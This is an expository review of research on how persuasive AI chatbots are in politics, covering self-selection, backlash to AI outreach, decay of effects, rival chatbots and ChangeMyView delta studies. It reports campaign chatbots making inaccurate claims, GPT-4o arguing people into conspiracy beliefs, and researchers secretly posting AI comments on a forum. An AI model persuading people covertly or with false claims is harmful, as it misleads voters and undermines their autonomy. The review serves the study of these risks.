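In this example, the volunteers are less than half as persuadable as the people who talk only when required to. A campaign that multiplied its 20% uptake by the survey effect of 10 points would expect an average gain of 2 points among everyone it reached, but would get 1. If support in the free-choice group had been 43%, the effect on volunteers would have been 15 points, and the campaign would have gained 3 points instead of the expected 2.

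A difference of 2 points in one group therefore changes the estimate from 5 to 15. With 1,000 people per group, errors of that size are common, and the 95% confidence interval for the volunteers' effect would run from about −17 to 27. Narrowing it to 5 points either side of the estimate would take around 18,500 people per group, or fewer if the researchers also asked for opinions beforehand. The estimate becomes less precise as uptake falls, because the gap between the groups is divided by the smaller share of people who take part. At an uptake of 0.9%, no affordable sample would be large enough for this design to work.

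The original data show the same difficulty. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the guide to a software package by the political scientist Thomas Leeper, applies the method to Republicans' feelings about Barack Obama. The treatment lowered their ratings by an estimated 9.5 points among people who would choose it and 3.4 points among those who would not. The standard errors were 13.1 and 7.1, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two groups or a large one in either direction.

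The method also assumes that choosing doesn't change how people react. Someone who has picked a conversation may be more open to it than if a researcher had assigned it, and researchers would then mistake the effect of having a choice for a trait of the volunteers. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues later developed a version in which participants state their preference before learning whether they will get to choose, so researchers can look separately at people with the same stated preference. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, introduces a design for estimating how the effect of a political message changes with how likely people are to select it, instead of dividing them into those who would and those who wouldn't.

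### Whether volunteers are easier to persuade

The best-known results come from television. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Arceneaux and Johnson had some participants watch partisan news shows and let others switch to entertainment. The partisan shows had less effect when people could switch, and more effect on people who preferred entertainment than on people who liked watching news. People who seek out political television tend to know more and have firmer opinions, so they are harder to persuade. If chatbots follow this pattern, survey experiments overstate the effect on people who would choose to take part, and they also don't account for those who would decline.

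In Lin and colleagues' exploratory results, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among people who were more involved in politics. The voters most likely to agree to chat with a campaign's AI are probably high on both, so the two tendencies would work against each other. Someone who starts a conversation because they have a question may also be more persuadable than a paid participant with no prior interest in the subject.

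Why people accept an offer to talk to a chatbot probably matters too. Offering a dollar attracts people who want the money, and many of those who clicked on the paid Meta ad said nothing to the chatbot. An offer such as "ask our candidate's AI anything" would attract a mix of supporters, undecided voters and people who want to argue, and no survey panel reproduces that mix.

None of the chatbot experiments described so far had a free-choice group. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently from their participants, many of whom came back for several sessions. The AI's lead over human persuaders appeared in participants' first session and held in 45 of 49 subgroups, which suggests that its ranking doesn't depend much on who takes part. These results are weaker evidence about the size of the effect on volunteers. For now, there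 is no good case for adjusting a chatbot's survey effect up or down to allow for self-selection, but the uncertainty justifies a wide range around it. A range from half to double the measured effect wouldn't be excessive.

A free-choice group in a chatbot experiment would help even if the estimates were rough. The alternative to the chat would matter a lot, because more people will choose a political conversation over a dull video than over their favourite show. Coppock thinks the most promising approach to studying attention is a mock social media feed, in which researchers control the mix of posts and record what people linger on and click. One of the posts could be an invitation to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Participants would still be on a paid panel, with little else to do during the study, so uptake would be higher than in real settings. But the experiment would show who accepts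 the invitation, and a survey afterwards would measure how much those people changed their minds.

### How people react to the offer

Most people contacted by a campaign's chatbot will never have a real conversation with it. The calculation so far has assumed that the contact leaves their opinions unchanged, but that may not be true if they dislike hearing from a machine.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested reactions in Britain and the United States in February and March 2026, with 1,800 people from Prolific in each country. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform people or persuade them.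 Participants rated the idea on scales from 1 to 7.

The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating. A plus sign means a higher score on the item named.

| Rating | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
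| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Avoiding campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People thought worse of AI outreach on every measure except their own willingness to take part. The AI label seems to have little effect on stated willingness. Its estimated effects in the United States and Britain could easily be due to chance, and the confidence intervals rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points in either country. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest instead that willingness had little room to fall, because few people wanted to talk to an opponent about a cherished issue. But willingness averaged 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, with answers spread widely across the scale. Announcing that the campaign wanted to persuade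 also lowered it in Britain, though the American estimate could easily be due to chance.

Stated willingness is a poor guide to actual uptake, though. Only 0.9% of those who saw the paid Meta ad wrote to the chatbot more than once, far fewer than an average near the middle of the willingness scale might suggest. Survey participants were also imagining the outreach and had already agreed to answer a survey. The result is some evidence that disclosing the AI won't drive people away from a conversation, but it is of almost no use for estimating how many would start one.

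The researchers had expected people to object more strongly to the use of AI when the outreach was meant to persuade them, but they found no sign of this in either country. In Britain, adding AI did less damage on four of the six ratings when the outreach was already persuasive. A campaign that presents its chatbot as a neutral source of information would therefore probably still face the penalty. Participants who saw AI as risky reacted more strongly than others. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to an AI, though this pattern was not clear in the United States. A chatbot might therefore reach some people whom a canvasser would not.

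Campaigns may care most about the last row of the table. Using AI worsened people's view of the organisation by about half a point out of 7, and far more people see the offer of a conversation than have one. If uptake matched that of the paid Meta ad, conversations with the chatbot would raise average support for the campaign's position by only about 0.045 percentage points. If support fell by the same amount among everyone who declined, the gain would disappear. No survey experiment on the conversation itself could detect this drop, because it would occur among people who never had one.

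Whether such a backlash exists is unknown. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured what people thought of the outreach and the organisation, but not whether their opinions on the issue changed. Every campaign in their study also opposed the participant on an issue the participant cared about a great deal, which is likely to produce the strongest reaction. People may be more tolerant of a chatbot from their own side, and many would scroll past an ad without forming a view of it. A field experiment could settle this by randomly assigning areas to see the offer and then surveying everyone there, including those who ignored it. Detecting changes of a few hundredths of a point would require an enormous sample, but a much smaller one could rule out a backlash large enough to worry a campaign.

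## Allowing for opposing messages, repetition and fading

Most survey experiments end minutes after the conversation, before participants have had time to forget it, hear opposing arguments or talk to the chatbot again. Forgetting and opposing arguments usually shrink the effect. Further conversations could enlarge it and are the main reason a one-session survey might understate how much AI can persuade.

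### How much of the effect remains

Each follow-up in the table compares randomly assigned groups, so the shares are measured in broadly the same way.

| Study and measure | Delay | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, preference between Harris and Trump | More than a month | 26% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, agreement on British political issues after talking to GPT-4o | One month | 36% and 42%, in two sets of conversations |
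| Chen and colleagues, average answer to three immigration questions | Five weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, share supporting in-state tuition | Five weeks | 45% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, agreement on British policies in the comparison with human persuaders | Five to ten months | 15% |

Most accounts of the American study give a third instead of 26%. The higher figure comes from a different calculation, in which Lin and colleagues checked how well each person's change of opinion right after the conversation predicted their change more than a month later. For each point someone moved at first, about 0.34 points remained.

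That number is fairly precise, but it doesn't use the random assignment, and it can make persuasion seem to last where there was none. Suppose a woman whose real rating is 60 carelessly marks 55 before the conversation, then 60 both after it and a month later. Her 5-point change seems to have lasted in full, although the chatbot did nothing. If such slips were the only reason answers changed, the method would still show nearly half of the change lasting. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, but this barely helps when slips are small compared with the differences between people.

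Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. The gap between people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump one shrank from 2.9 points to about 0.75, too little to distinguish from zero. When asked about voting at the follow-up, the pro-Harris group was still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, almost the same as at first. The pro-Trump group was only 0.04 points more likely to choose Trump, down from 2.2. Each follow-up estimate could be off by about 2.5 points either way. Vargiu and Nai treat the follow-up as evidence against the criticism that the shifts were fleeting, but the American data are too noisy to settle whether they were.

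The Yale study by Chen and colleagues gives higher figures, partly because it measured the average answer on a five-point scale. Someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" and later settles in the middle keeps half of the change on that scale, but no longer counts as a supporter. The chatbot's effect on the average answer fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, so 57% remained. On each of the three questions, between 37% and 45% of the gain in supporters remained.

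Because of sampling error, the 57% could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, so the British and Yale results may not differ. The teacher's film in the Yale study kept 56% of its effect, so there is no sign that a conversation's effect lasts longer than a video's.

### People who don't come back

More people drop out before a follow-up than during the first session. In the American study, 16% were missing at follow-up. When Lin and colleagues recalculated, assuming the chatbot's effect had disappeared in all of them, the figure fell from a third to a quarter.

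About a third of the Yale participants were missing at five weeks, so the same assumption matters more there. It would reduce the 57% to about 37% and the tuition figure from 45% to 29%. The assumption is deliberately harsh, since people who skip a survey haven't necessarily forgotten the conversation. But those who returned were about two years older on average and more often white, and they may have been more interested in the subject. The British figures of 36% and 42% cover only people who answered both surveys.

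For a conversation held about a month before polling day, it seems reasonable to assume that 25% to 45% of the initial effect lasts until the vote. The lower half of that range is a better fit for a reader who has only a count of supporters.

### How quickly the effect fades

Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months, yet 15% remained in the British follow-up at five to ten months. The 40% and 15% figures come from different experiments, but newspaper opinion pieces have shown a similar pattern. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier research, that about half of their effect disappeared within ten days and the rest lasted for up to a month. Using the follow-up closest to the delay in question is therefore safer than applying a constant rate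 of loss.

None of the studies in the table asked for opinions again within the first few weeks, the period that matters for a campaign's final push. Baum and colleagues did this with partisan news. In one experiment in July 2021, they showed Americans a clip from MSNBC, Fox News or a cookery channel, then asked which of nine technology companies the government should break up. Compared with the cookery clip, the MSNBC clip raised the number of companies people wanted broken up by 0.49 immediately and by 0.23 a week later, so about half the effect remained.

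A companion experiment with written articles gave inconsistent results. After a week, the effect of the Fox articles on the same question had almost vanished, while the effect of the MSNBC articles had grown. Only 38% of participants came back, and the initial effects were small, so chance could easily explain the difference. For conversations in the last week or so of a campaign, it is sensible to assume that half the effect lasts, but this is only a guess.

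Much more of the effect lasted in an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. People may hold on to a corrected belief about facts for longer than a new preference about policy. The participants had also probably met fewer people trying to change their minds back than a voter meets during a campaign.

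### Hearing both sides

These studies didn't include replies from the other side. Political scientists have included such replies in experiments on framing, or presenting an issue in a way that stresses one consideration over others.

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people about government spending on the poor. Some heard that it would give poor people a chance to get ahead, some heard that it would mean higher taxes, and some heard both arguments. Hearing only one argument moved opinion toward that side. People who heard both gave answers that matched their general political values more closely.

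Two opposing messages can change individual opinions without changing the average. Liberals may move one way and conservatives the other, and an experiment that reports only the average would show no effect.

Chong and Druckman (2007) also varied the strength of the arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They first tested which arguments people found strong or weak, then randomly assigned participants to different combinations of them. The arguments were about a plan to limit urban growth or whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Participants who saw a strong argument opposed by a weak one were swayed by the strong one, while those who saw two strong opposing arguments ended up with more moderate opinions. An argument's strength mattered more than repetition.

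adambrown.info's paper summary, *Chong and Druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, concludes that single-frame studies overstate how much framing matters, because most contentious issues have at least two strong frames. The same concern applies to experiments in which a chatbot argues unopposed. The finding also suggests that the correction depends on how strong the opposing case is, so no single percentage can suit every issue.

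The effect of opposing messages also depends on their timing. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who thought the issue through carefully tended to stick with their earlier opinion.

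The first message can also have the advantage when people choose what they read. In an experiment on health care policy that gave participants this choice, they kept the opinion they had formed from the first argument and rejected later arguments. A voter who has chosen to question a chatbot for ten minutes may behave more like these participants than like someone who has just heard a slogan. If so, later opposing messages would undo less of the chatbot's effect than the older framing experiments suggest.

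There is some evidence, also about conspiracy theories, on what happens when a rebuttal follows AI persuasion. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. This raised their belief in it, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase. However, the participants had only just acquired the belief, and the correction came soon after and in the same format. A voter who hears a rival party's rebuttal three weeks later may react differently. No one seems to have run a political version of the experiment, in which some voters talk to one party's chatbot, some to the other's, and some to both.

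### Arguments that people have already heard

Politics also affects participants before they enter a study. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, showed that a message can seem to have no effect because people have already responded to an earlier one like it. They used one study in which they controlled what participants had heard beforehand and another in which participants had heard it through ordinary events.

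A small survey effect can therefore mean that an argument is weak or that it had already persuaded people before the survey. Suppose a party's case on taxes has moved voters by 8 points over a year of news coverage, and a chatbot repeating it moves them by another point. That one point correctly estimates what the chatbot adds but understates how persuasive the argument is.

A campaign's formula depends on whether voters will have heard more before they use the chatbot than participants had heard before the survey. They probably will have if the survey asks about an obscure ballot measure in June and the conversations take place in late October, after months of ads, but probably not if both take place in the last weeks of a presidential race.

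Competing news and ads probably caused part of the fading that Lin and colleagues measured, because the weeks between their two American surveys fell during the presidential campaign. Lowering the estimate further for opposing messages makes sense only if the other side is likely to respond more strongly than it did then, for example with its own chatbot.

### Whether rival chatbots cancel out

If both sides use persuasive AI, their effects on the election result could largely cancel out. That would require both sides to have similar access to voters, similarly persuasive chatbots and audiences that respond in similar ways.

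Access matters because few people talk to any one chatbot. If two campaigns each reach a random 1% of voters, only about one voter in 10,000 will talk to both chatbots, whereas participants in the framing experiments heard the two cases side by side. The effects can still offset each other in the total vote, but only if the campaigns reach similar numbers of people. If each conversation moves support by 10 percentage points and one campaign reaches 3% of voters while the other reaches 1%, the first has a net gain of 0.2 points (0.3 − 0.1). A company that runs a popular assistant could have a much larger advantage in access than either campaign has over the other.

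The evidence is mixed on whether a campaign with a better model would keep its advantage over an opponent. In the British experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released seven months apart. Later training appears to have made the newer one about 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A campaign with the newer version would therefore have had a real advantage. But the researchers' training method made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older version, so the weaker side may be able to catch up cheaply.

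Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than even elite debaters, so a side that replies with people would struggle to match one that uses AI in long typed conversations. The same model may also argue one side better than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this kind of imbalance in debates of three turns per side. The judge was apparently another language model, so the result may not hold for human listeners.

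In the election experiments, opposing chatbots had only modestly different effects. The pro-Carney chatbot in Canada raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 5.0 percentage points, and the version of the pro-Poilievre chatbot that could use facts raised his by 7.2. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The chatbots were less evenly matched on accuracy. According to Vargiu and Nai, those promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models. This could help the other side, since false claims are easier to rebut.

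The effects of two equally persuasive opposing chatbots would not cancel out completely. Lin and colleagues found that American voters who talked to their own side's chatbot became about 2 points more certain to vote, on a 0–100 scale, than those who talked to the other side's. This happened among both Harris and Trump supporters, but there was no clear similar effect in Canada. Two campaigns that each energized their own supporters could therefore raise turnout without changing the margin. If people with little trust in AI refuse to talk to either chatbot, the campaigns would also be competing for an unrepresentative part of the electorate.

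Rival chatbots will probably offset part of each other's effect in a high-profile race, where both parties have money and staff. This is less likely in a local race or a ballot measure with one well-funded side, and field experiments have found the largest effects of campaigning in those same contests.

### Talking to a chatbot more than once

Each session in these experiments is short, but people can use an assistant every day for years. The effect of this repeated use depends on how quickly persuasion fades and whether later conversations add as much as the first.

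Suppose each monthly conversation raises support by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated gain remains a month later. The gain is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never rises above 16.7. If the conversations were weekly and 80% of the gain remained from one week to the next (about the same monthly rate of loss), the ceiling would be 50 points.

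The second figure is far too optimistic, because by the tenth conversation the chatbot would have used its best arguments and the people who were easiest to persuade would already agree with it. But the example shows why a survey might be a poor guide to the influence of an assistant that people use every day, even if it accurately measures the effect of a single conversation.

Research on news gives little support for the idea that repeated exposure adds up to large effects. In the studies reviewed by Baum and colleagues, Levendusky found that repeated exposure to like-minded partisan media polarized people more than a single exposure did, but the second exposure added less than the first. Lecheler and de Vreese found that repetition may add nothing. Records of voting and television viewing do show that opinions shift over time among people who watch partisan channels, but it is hard to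 tell whether the channels changed these viewers or attracted people who were already changing.

Baum and colleagues tested repetition directly in November 2017. They randomly assigned some participants to read an article about legalizing marijuana, styled to look like Fox News or MSNBC, in one weekly survey or in two. Others read about grocery shopping. They found no reliable sign that two articles had more effect than one. But no combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about whether the effect accumulates.

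Baum and colleagues calculated that the simplest design would need 11,028 people to reliably detect a difference between the effects of one Fox article and two, even if two had twice the effect of one. They concluded that such experiments are infeasible for most researchers.

That conclusion may not apply to chatbots, because the required sample shrinks with the square of the effect. A Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations. A 12.9-point shift is about three times as large if answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30. At that size, a study would need about 1,200 people if two conversations had twice the effect of one. If their effects were in a ratio of 14 to 10, as in the monthly example, it would need about 7,700. Researchers would have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout, but the largest AI studies had far more participants than this.

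There is still no good evidence on whether political persuasion by a chatbot builds up over weeks. Chen and colleagues tested only one conversation. They expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and feel attached to them, but note that keeping people talking would also cost a campaign more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT over four weeks, but they measured loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, not political opinions. A trial like this would test whether persuasion builds up if it added a few questions about policy and gave some of the chatbots a slight political slant. Participants would need to be told about the slant afterwards.

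For now, estimates of a campaign chatbot's effect need little upward adjustment for repetition, because few people talk to one even once. The case for a larger adjustment is much stronger for general-purpose assistants, which people already use many times a week.

### The direction of each correction

| Correction | Effect on a one-session estimate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fading over about a month | Lowers it by roughly half to three quarters | Fairly strong: three AI studies with random assignment, but imprecise |
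| Dropout before the follow-up | Probably lowers it further | Moderate: the number missing is known, but their opinions are not |
| Opposing arguments afterwards | Usually lowers it; partly included in fading already | Strong for framing, very limited for AI |
| Arguments heard beforehand | Lowers it if voters have heard more than participants had | Moderate, from older research |
| A rival chatbot | Lowers the net gain, by an amount that depends on access, quality and audience | Weak: no direct test |
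| Repeated conversations | Probably raises it, by an unknown amount | Very weak: no test of political opinions |

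## Using ChangeMyView deltas as evidence

Users of r/ChangeMyView argue with each other and award a delta when a reply changes their view. They do this without pay, so the forum appeals to anyone who doubts survey results. Researchers have studied its deltas for a decade, and OpenAI used its posts to test how persuasive new models were. But a delta is very different from a shift on a survey scale, and the success rate depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

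### The rules

ChangeMyView opened in January 2013. Original posters are supposed to accept that they may be wrong, and they must explain their opinion in at least 500 characters and reply to challengers within about three hours. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019), comments must challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. Moderators ban rude users.

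Any user whose view has changed can award a delta, whether or not they started the thread. They reply to the comment that persuaded them, including the delta symbol and an explanation of what changed. A bot then records the award and updates a public leaderboard.

ChangeMyView users can award a delta without abandoning their opinion. The Next Web describes a poster who thought hospitals should force overweight people to lose weight, as they force anorexic patients to gain it. A commenter answered that hospitals admit anorexic patients because of immediate dangers such as an irregular heartbeat, and would also admit an obese person in immediate danger. The poster awarded a delta but wrote that the point addressed only "a small part" of their thinking.

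### Comparing replies to the same post

Much of the research uses a dataset from *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016). It contains 20,626 threads from January 2013 to August 2015, with about 1.26 million posts and comments. *Winning Arguments* counts only deltas given by original posters. About 30% of threads with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the original poster ended in a delta.

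People may be easier to persuade on some topics, such as tipping, than on others, such as abortion, so Tan and colleagues compared replies within the same thread. They matched each successful challenger with the unsuccessful one whose opening reply used the most similar words. They left out opening replies of fewer than 50 words and threads with fewer than ten challengers. This gave them 3,456 pairs for finding patterns and 807 later pairs for testing them.

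The longer of two opening replies won about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Successful replies also had more links and calmer language, and their vocabulary overlapped less with the original post. These three differences remained when the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one. A statistical model based only on word overlap between the reply and the post picked the winner about 65% of the time.

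Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes a change of view. Someone who adds links may also know the subject better, in which case adding links to a weak reply would achieve little.

A later study of the same data shows why this caution matters. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in replies from about 3,000 of the discussions. Conceding points and showing empathy were associated with more deltas, and attacking the other person's assumptions with fewer. Logic and evidence were also associated with slightly fewer deltas, yet in the randomized British experiments on 707 issues, telling a chatbot to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive. Part of the link between conceding points and deltas may be reverse causation, since it's easier to concede a point to a poster who is already giving ground.

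### What a delta records

A delta is a yes-or-no signal, so it doesn't show how much a poster's view changed. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish full reversals, modified views, and concessions that leave the main opinion unchanged, but a poster can award the same delta for any of the three. They also think deltas almost certainly miss smaller changes. A poster whose confidence falls from 90% to 70% may not award a delta, while another may award one for a single good point and still hold 95% of the original view.

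Deltas are also public, so some posters may withhold one because they are too proud to admit that a stranger was right. Others may award one to thank someone for a long reply or to show that they are open-minded. Pride would lower the count and the other motives would raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Posters face many challengers at once, and the rules discourage anyone from taking the poster's side. If three challengers make the same point, the poster may award a delta only to the one who put it best or made it first.

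The forum doesn't survey posters later, so a delta can't show whether the new view lasted a week. Deltas also don't measure the effect on people who read the thread without commenting, who matter far more than the poster to someone interested in mass persuasion. A reply that persuaded 500 of these readers but not the original poster would count as a failure in nearly all of this research.

### Success rates and what researchers divide by

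Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used only the threads on social and political subjects from Tan and colleagues' collection. Of 864,890 comments, 7,254 (0.8%) counted as having changed a poster's view. Persuasion on the forum looks very rare by this measure, but fairly common if judged by the 30% of active threads that ended in a delta.

The difference comes mostly from the denominator, because a thread counts as a success if only one comment among dozens succeeds. The numerator also matters, because when a challenger won a delta after several comments, Dönmez and Falenska counted all of those comments as successful. They did so because the poster's view might have changed before the award.

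In an invented set of 100 threads, each thread has 40 comments, and ten different people challenge each poster. Thirty posters award a total of 45 deltas, each to a different challenger who has written two comments before receiving it.

| What the researcher counts | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads with at least one delta | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Challengers who won a delta | 45 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
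| Comments that directly received a delta | 45 | 4,000 | 1.1% |
| All comments by winners up to the delta | 90 | 4,000 | 2.3% |

If an AI account leaves one comment in each of these threads and wins a delta in 4.5% of them, it has done as well as the average human challenger. But a researcher who compared that rate with the 1.1% of all comments that win one would report that the AI was four times as persuasive as people. Readers of such a claim should check that both rates use the same unit.

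Comparing a delta rate with a survey result is even less reliable. In the British comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 24% to 34% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to a human persuader, and 48% did after talking to an AI. The human figures are roughly 30 to 40 times the forum's 0.8%, but that ratio doesn't measure skill at arguing because the settings differ. Survey participants have to read the messages and can change a rating in private, and some would have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat. A forum comment competes with dozens of others, and the poster may never read it.

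### Other reasons for winning a delta

Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early entry also helped among first-time commenters, so the effect probably isn't only due to regular users seeing new posts sooner and arguing better. Posters may stop reading after a while, or the first few replies may already have made the best points. An AI that answers every post within a minute would therefore have an advantage unrelated to what it writes.

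Matching replies within a thread controls for the poster and the topic, but one reply still usually arrives before the other. However, predicting from order alone which reply earned the delta was right in only 54% of the matched pairs, so order explains little of the 65% accuracy that Tan and colleagues reached using vocabulary.

Experienced challengers may also be better at picking posters who are already wavering, though such posters seem hard to spot from the post alone. When Tan and colleagues showed people pairs of posts, the people did no better than chance at telling which poster was open to persuasion.

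The length of an exchange can be misleading in a similar way. Challengers who replied to the poster a few times did better than those who replied once, but after five rounds they had almost no chance of a delta. A poster who is persuaded in round two usually awards the delta and stops arguing, so the long exchanges are mostly with people who weren't going to change their minds. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that further replies put people off.

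Views on some topics are harder to give up than views on others. Dönmez and Falenska's software classified about a third of the usable posts as neither social nor political, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that the forum under-represents polarizing political subjects. A high delta rate across the whole forum could therefore come largely from people changing their minds about films or etiquette. If one model happened to answer more threads on such topics than another, it would look more persuasive.

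An unknown amount of ChangeMyView material is missing because it was deleted. Tan and colleagues excluded threads whose posters had deleted their accounts before the researchers collected the data. The surviving threads would understate how often people are persuaded if posters tend to delete threads in which they were badly beaten, and overstate it if they tend to delete threads in which strangers annoyed them without changing their minds.

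Recent ChangeMyView data may include comments written by AI, a problem the original dataset didn't have. Dönmez and Falenska point out that comments from before 2016 can't have come from a language model. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. The share on ChangeMyView is unclear, but researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI comments there in an experiment.

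AI-written replies in the human comparison group tend to hide any real difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Suppose AI replies win deltas 6% of the time and human replies 3%. If AI wrote a fifth of the replies labelled human, the apparent human rate rises to 3.6%, and AI looks 1.7 times as persuasive as humans instead of twice as persuasive. Using old threads from before AI writing tools were common avoids this problem, but the forum has changed since then. It had about 211,000 subscribers when Tan and colleagues studied it and more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

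### OpenAI's percentile test

OpenAI used the forum's posts in its safety tests without posting anything there. According to the *o3-mini system card*, a safety report OpenAI published with the model in 2025, the company collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators saw each post with a reply from either a person or a model and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. From 3,000 grades, OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen AI reply would be graded more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one.

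GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored about 80% to 90%. OpenAI described this as between the 80th and 90th percentiles of humans, below the 95th percentile, its threshold for clearly superhuman performance. The 2022 version of ChatGPT had reached only the 38th percentile, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

The people who wrote the posts took no part in the test. The grades show which replies looked persuasive to someone who may never have held the opinion, so we can't use them to work out how many deltas the models would have received.

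A percentile also doesn't show the size of the difference. Suppose every AI reply gets a 4, while 85% of human replies get a 3 and the other 15% get a 5. The AI is then at the 85th percentile, although its average grade is only 0.7 points above the human average of 3.3. The choice of human replies matters too, because beating replies that had won deltas would be more impressive than beating typical ones. OpenAI says it collected "persuasive" replies but doesn't explain in the card how it chose them.

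Dönmez and Falenska compared AI replies with human replies that had won deltas. In 83% of cases, crowdworkers thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's view. The three models were much weaker than o1, and one was GPT-3.5-turbo. In OpenAI's test, a GPT-3.5 model had done worse than the average human reply. The 83% combines all three models, and the two studies used different questions and human replies, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But such a large gap suggests that ratings from outside judges depend a lot on how researchers set up the task.

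In its *deep research system card*, OpenAI reported the same 80th-to-90th-percentile result but said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, because real-world risk also depends on how people personalize content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations OpenAI had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which can't be measured by grading a single reply.

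Soon afterwards, the test lost its formal purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April version of its policy on severe risks, tracks three areas of capability, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The decision was about which harms OpenAI should track and wasn't based on a finding that the models had become less persuasive.

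### Asking models to predict deltas

Human grading costs money, so researchers might prefer to have a language model judge whether a reply would change the poster's mind. Chen, Chen and Li checked such judgements against real deltas in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026). They took 3,016 pairs of direct replies from Tan and colleagues' dataset. In each pair, one reply had won a delta without further exchange and the other, from the same thread, had not. Eight models, each playing the original poster, read the replies one at a time.

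The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had similar error rates but made opposite mistakes. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had won a delta, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. The two would therefore give very different estimates of how often people change their minds. The models in the study also tended to favour replies that stayed close to the wording of the post, whereas real posters were more likely to reward replies that brought in something new. All eight models became harder to persuade when asked to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster.

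Some of the disagreement comes from the deltas. A good reply may have failed because the poster never read it or because someone else had already made the same point, and no judge could detect this from the text alone. The threads have been public for about a decade, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which should have made the task easier. To know how much of the error comes from the models, we would need to measure how well people other than the poster predict the same deltas.

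Model predictions are currently a poor substitute for real deltas. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so averaging their predictions would probably keep the mistakes they share.

### Comparisons that deltas can support

Deltas are most useful for comparing two kinds of reply that researchers have randomly assigned to threads and posted at similar times. Random assignment keeps topic, experience and the choice of thread from biasing the comparison, and the original posters judge which replies changed their views. The comparison is fair, but it applies only to people who asked for a challenge.

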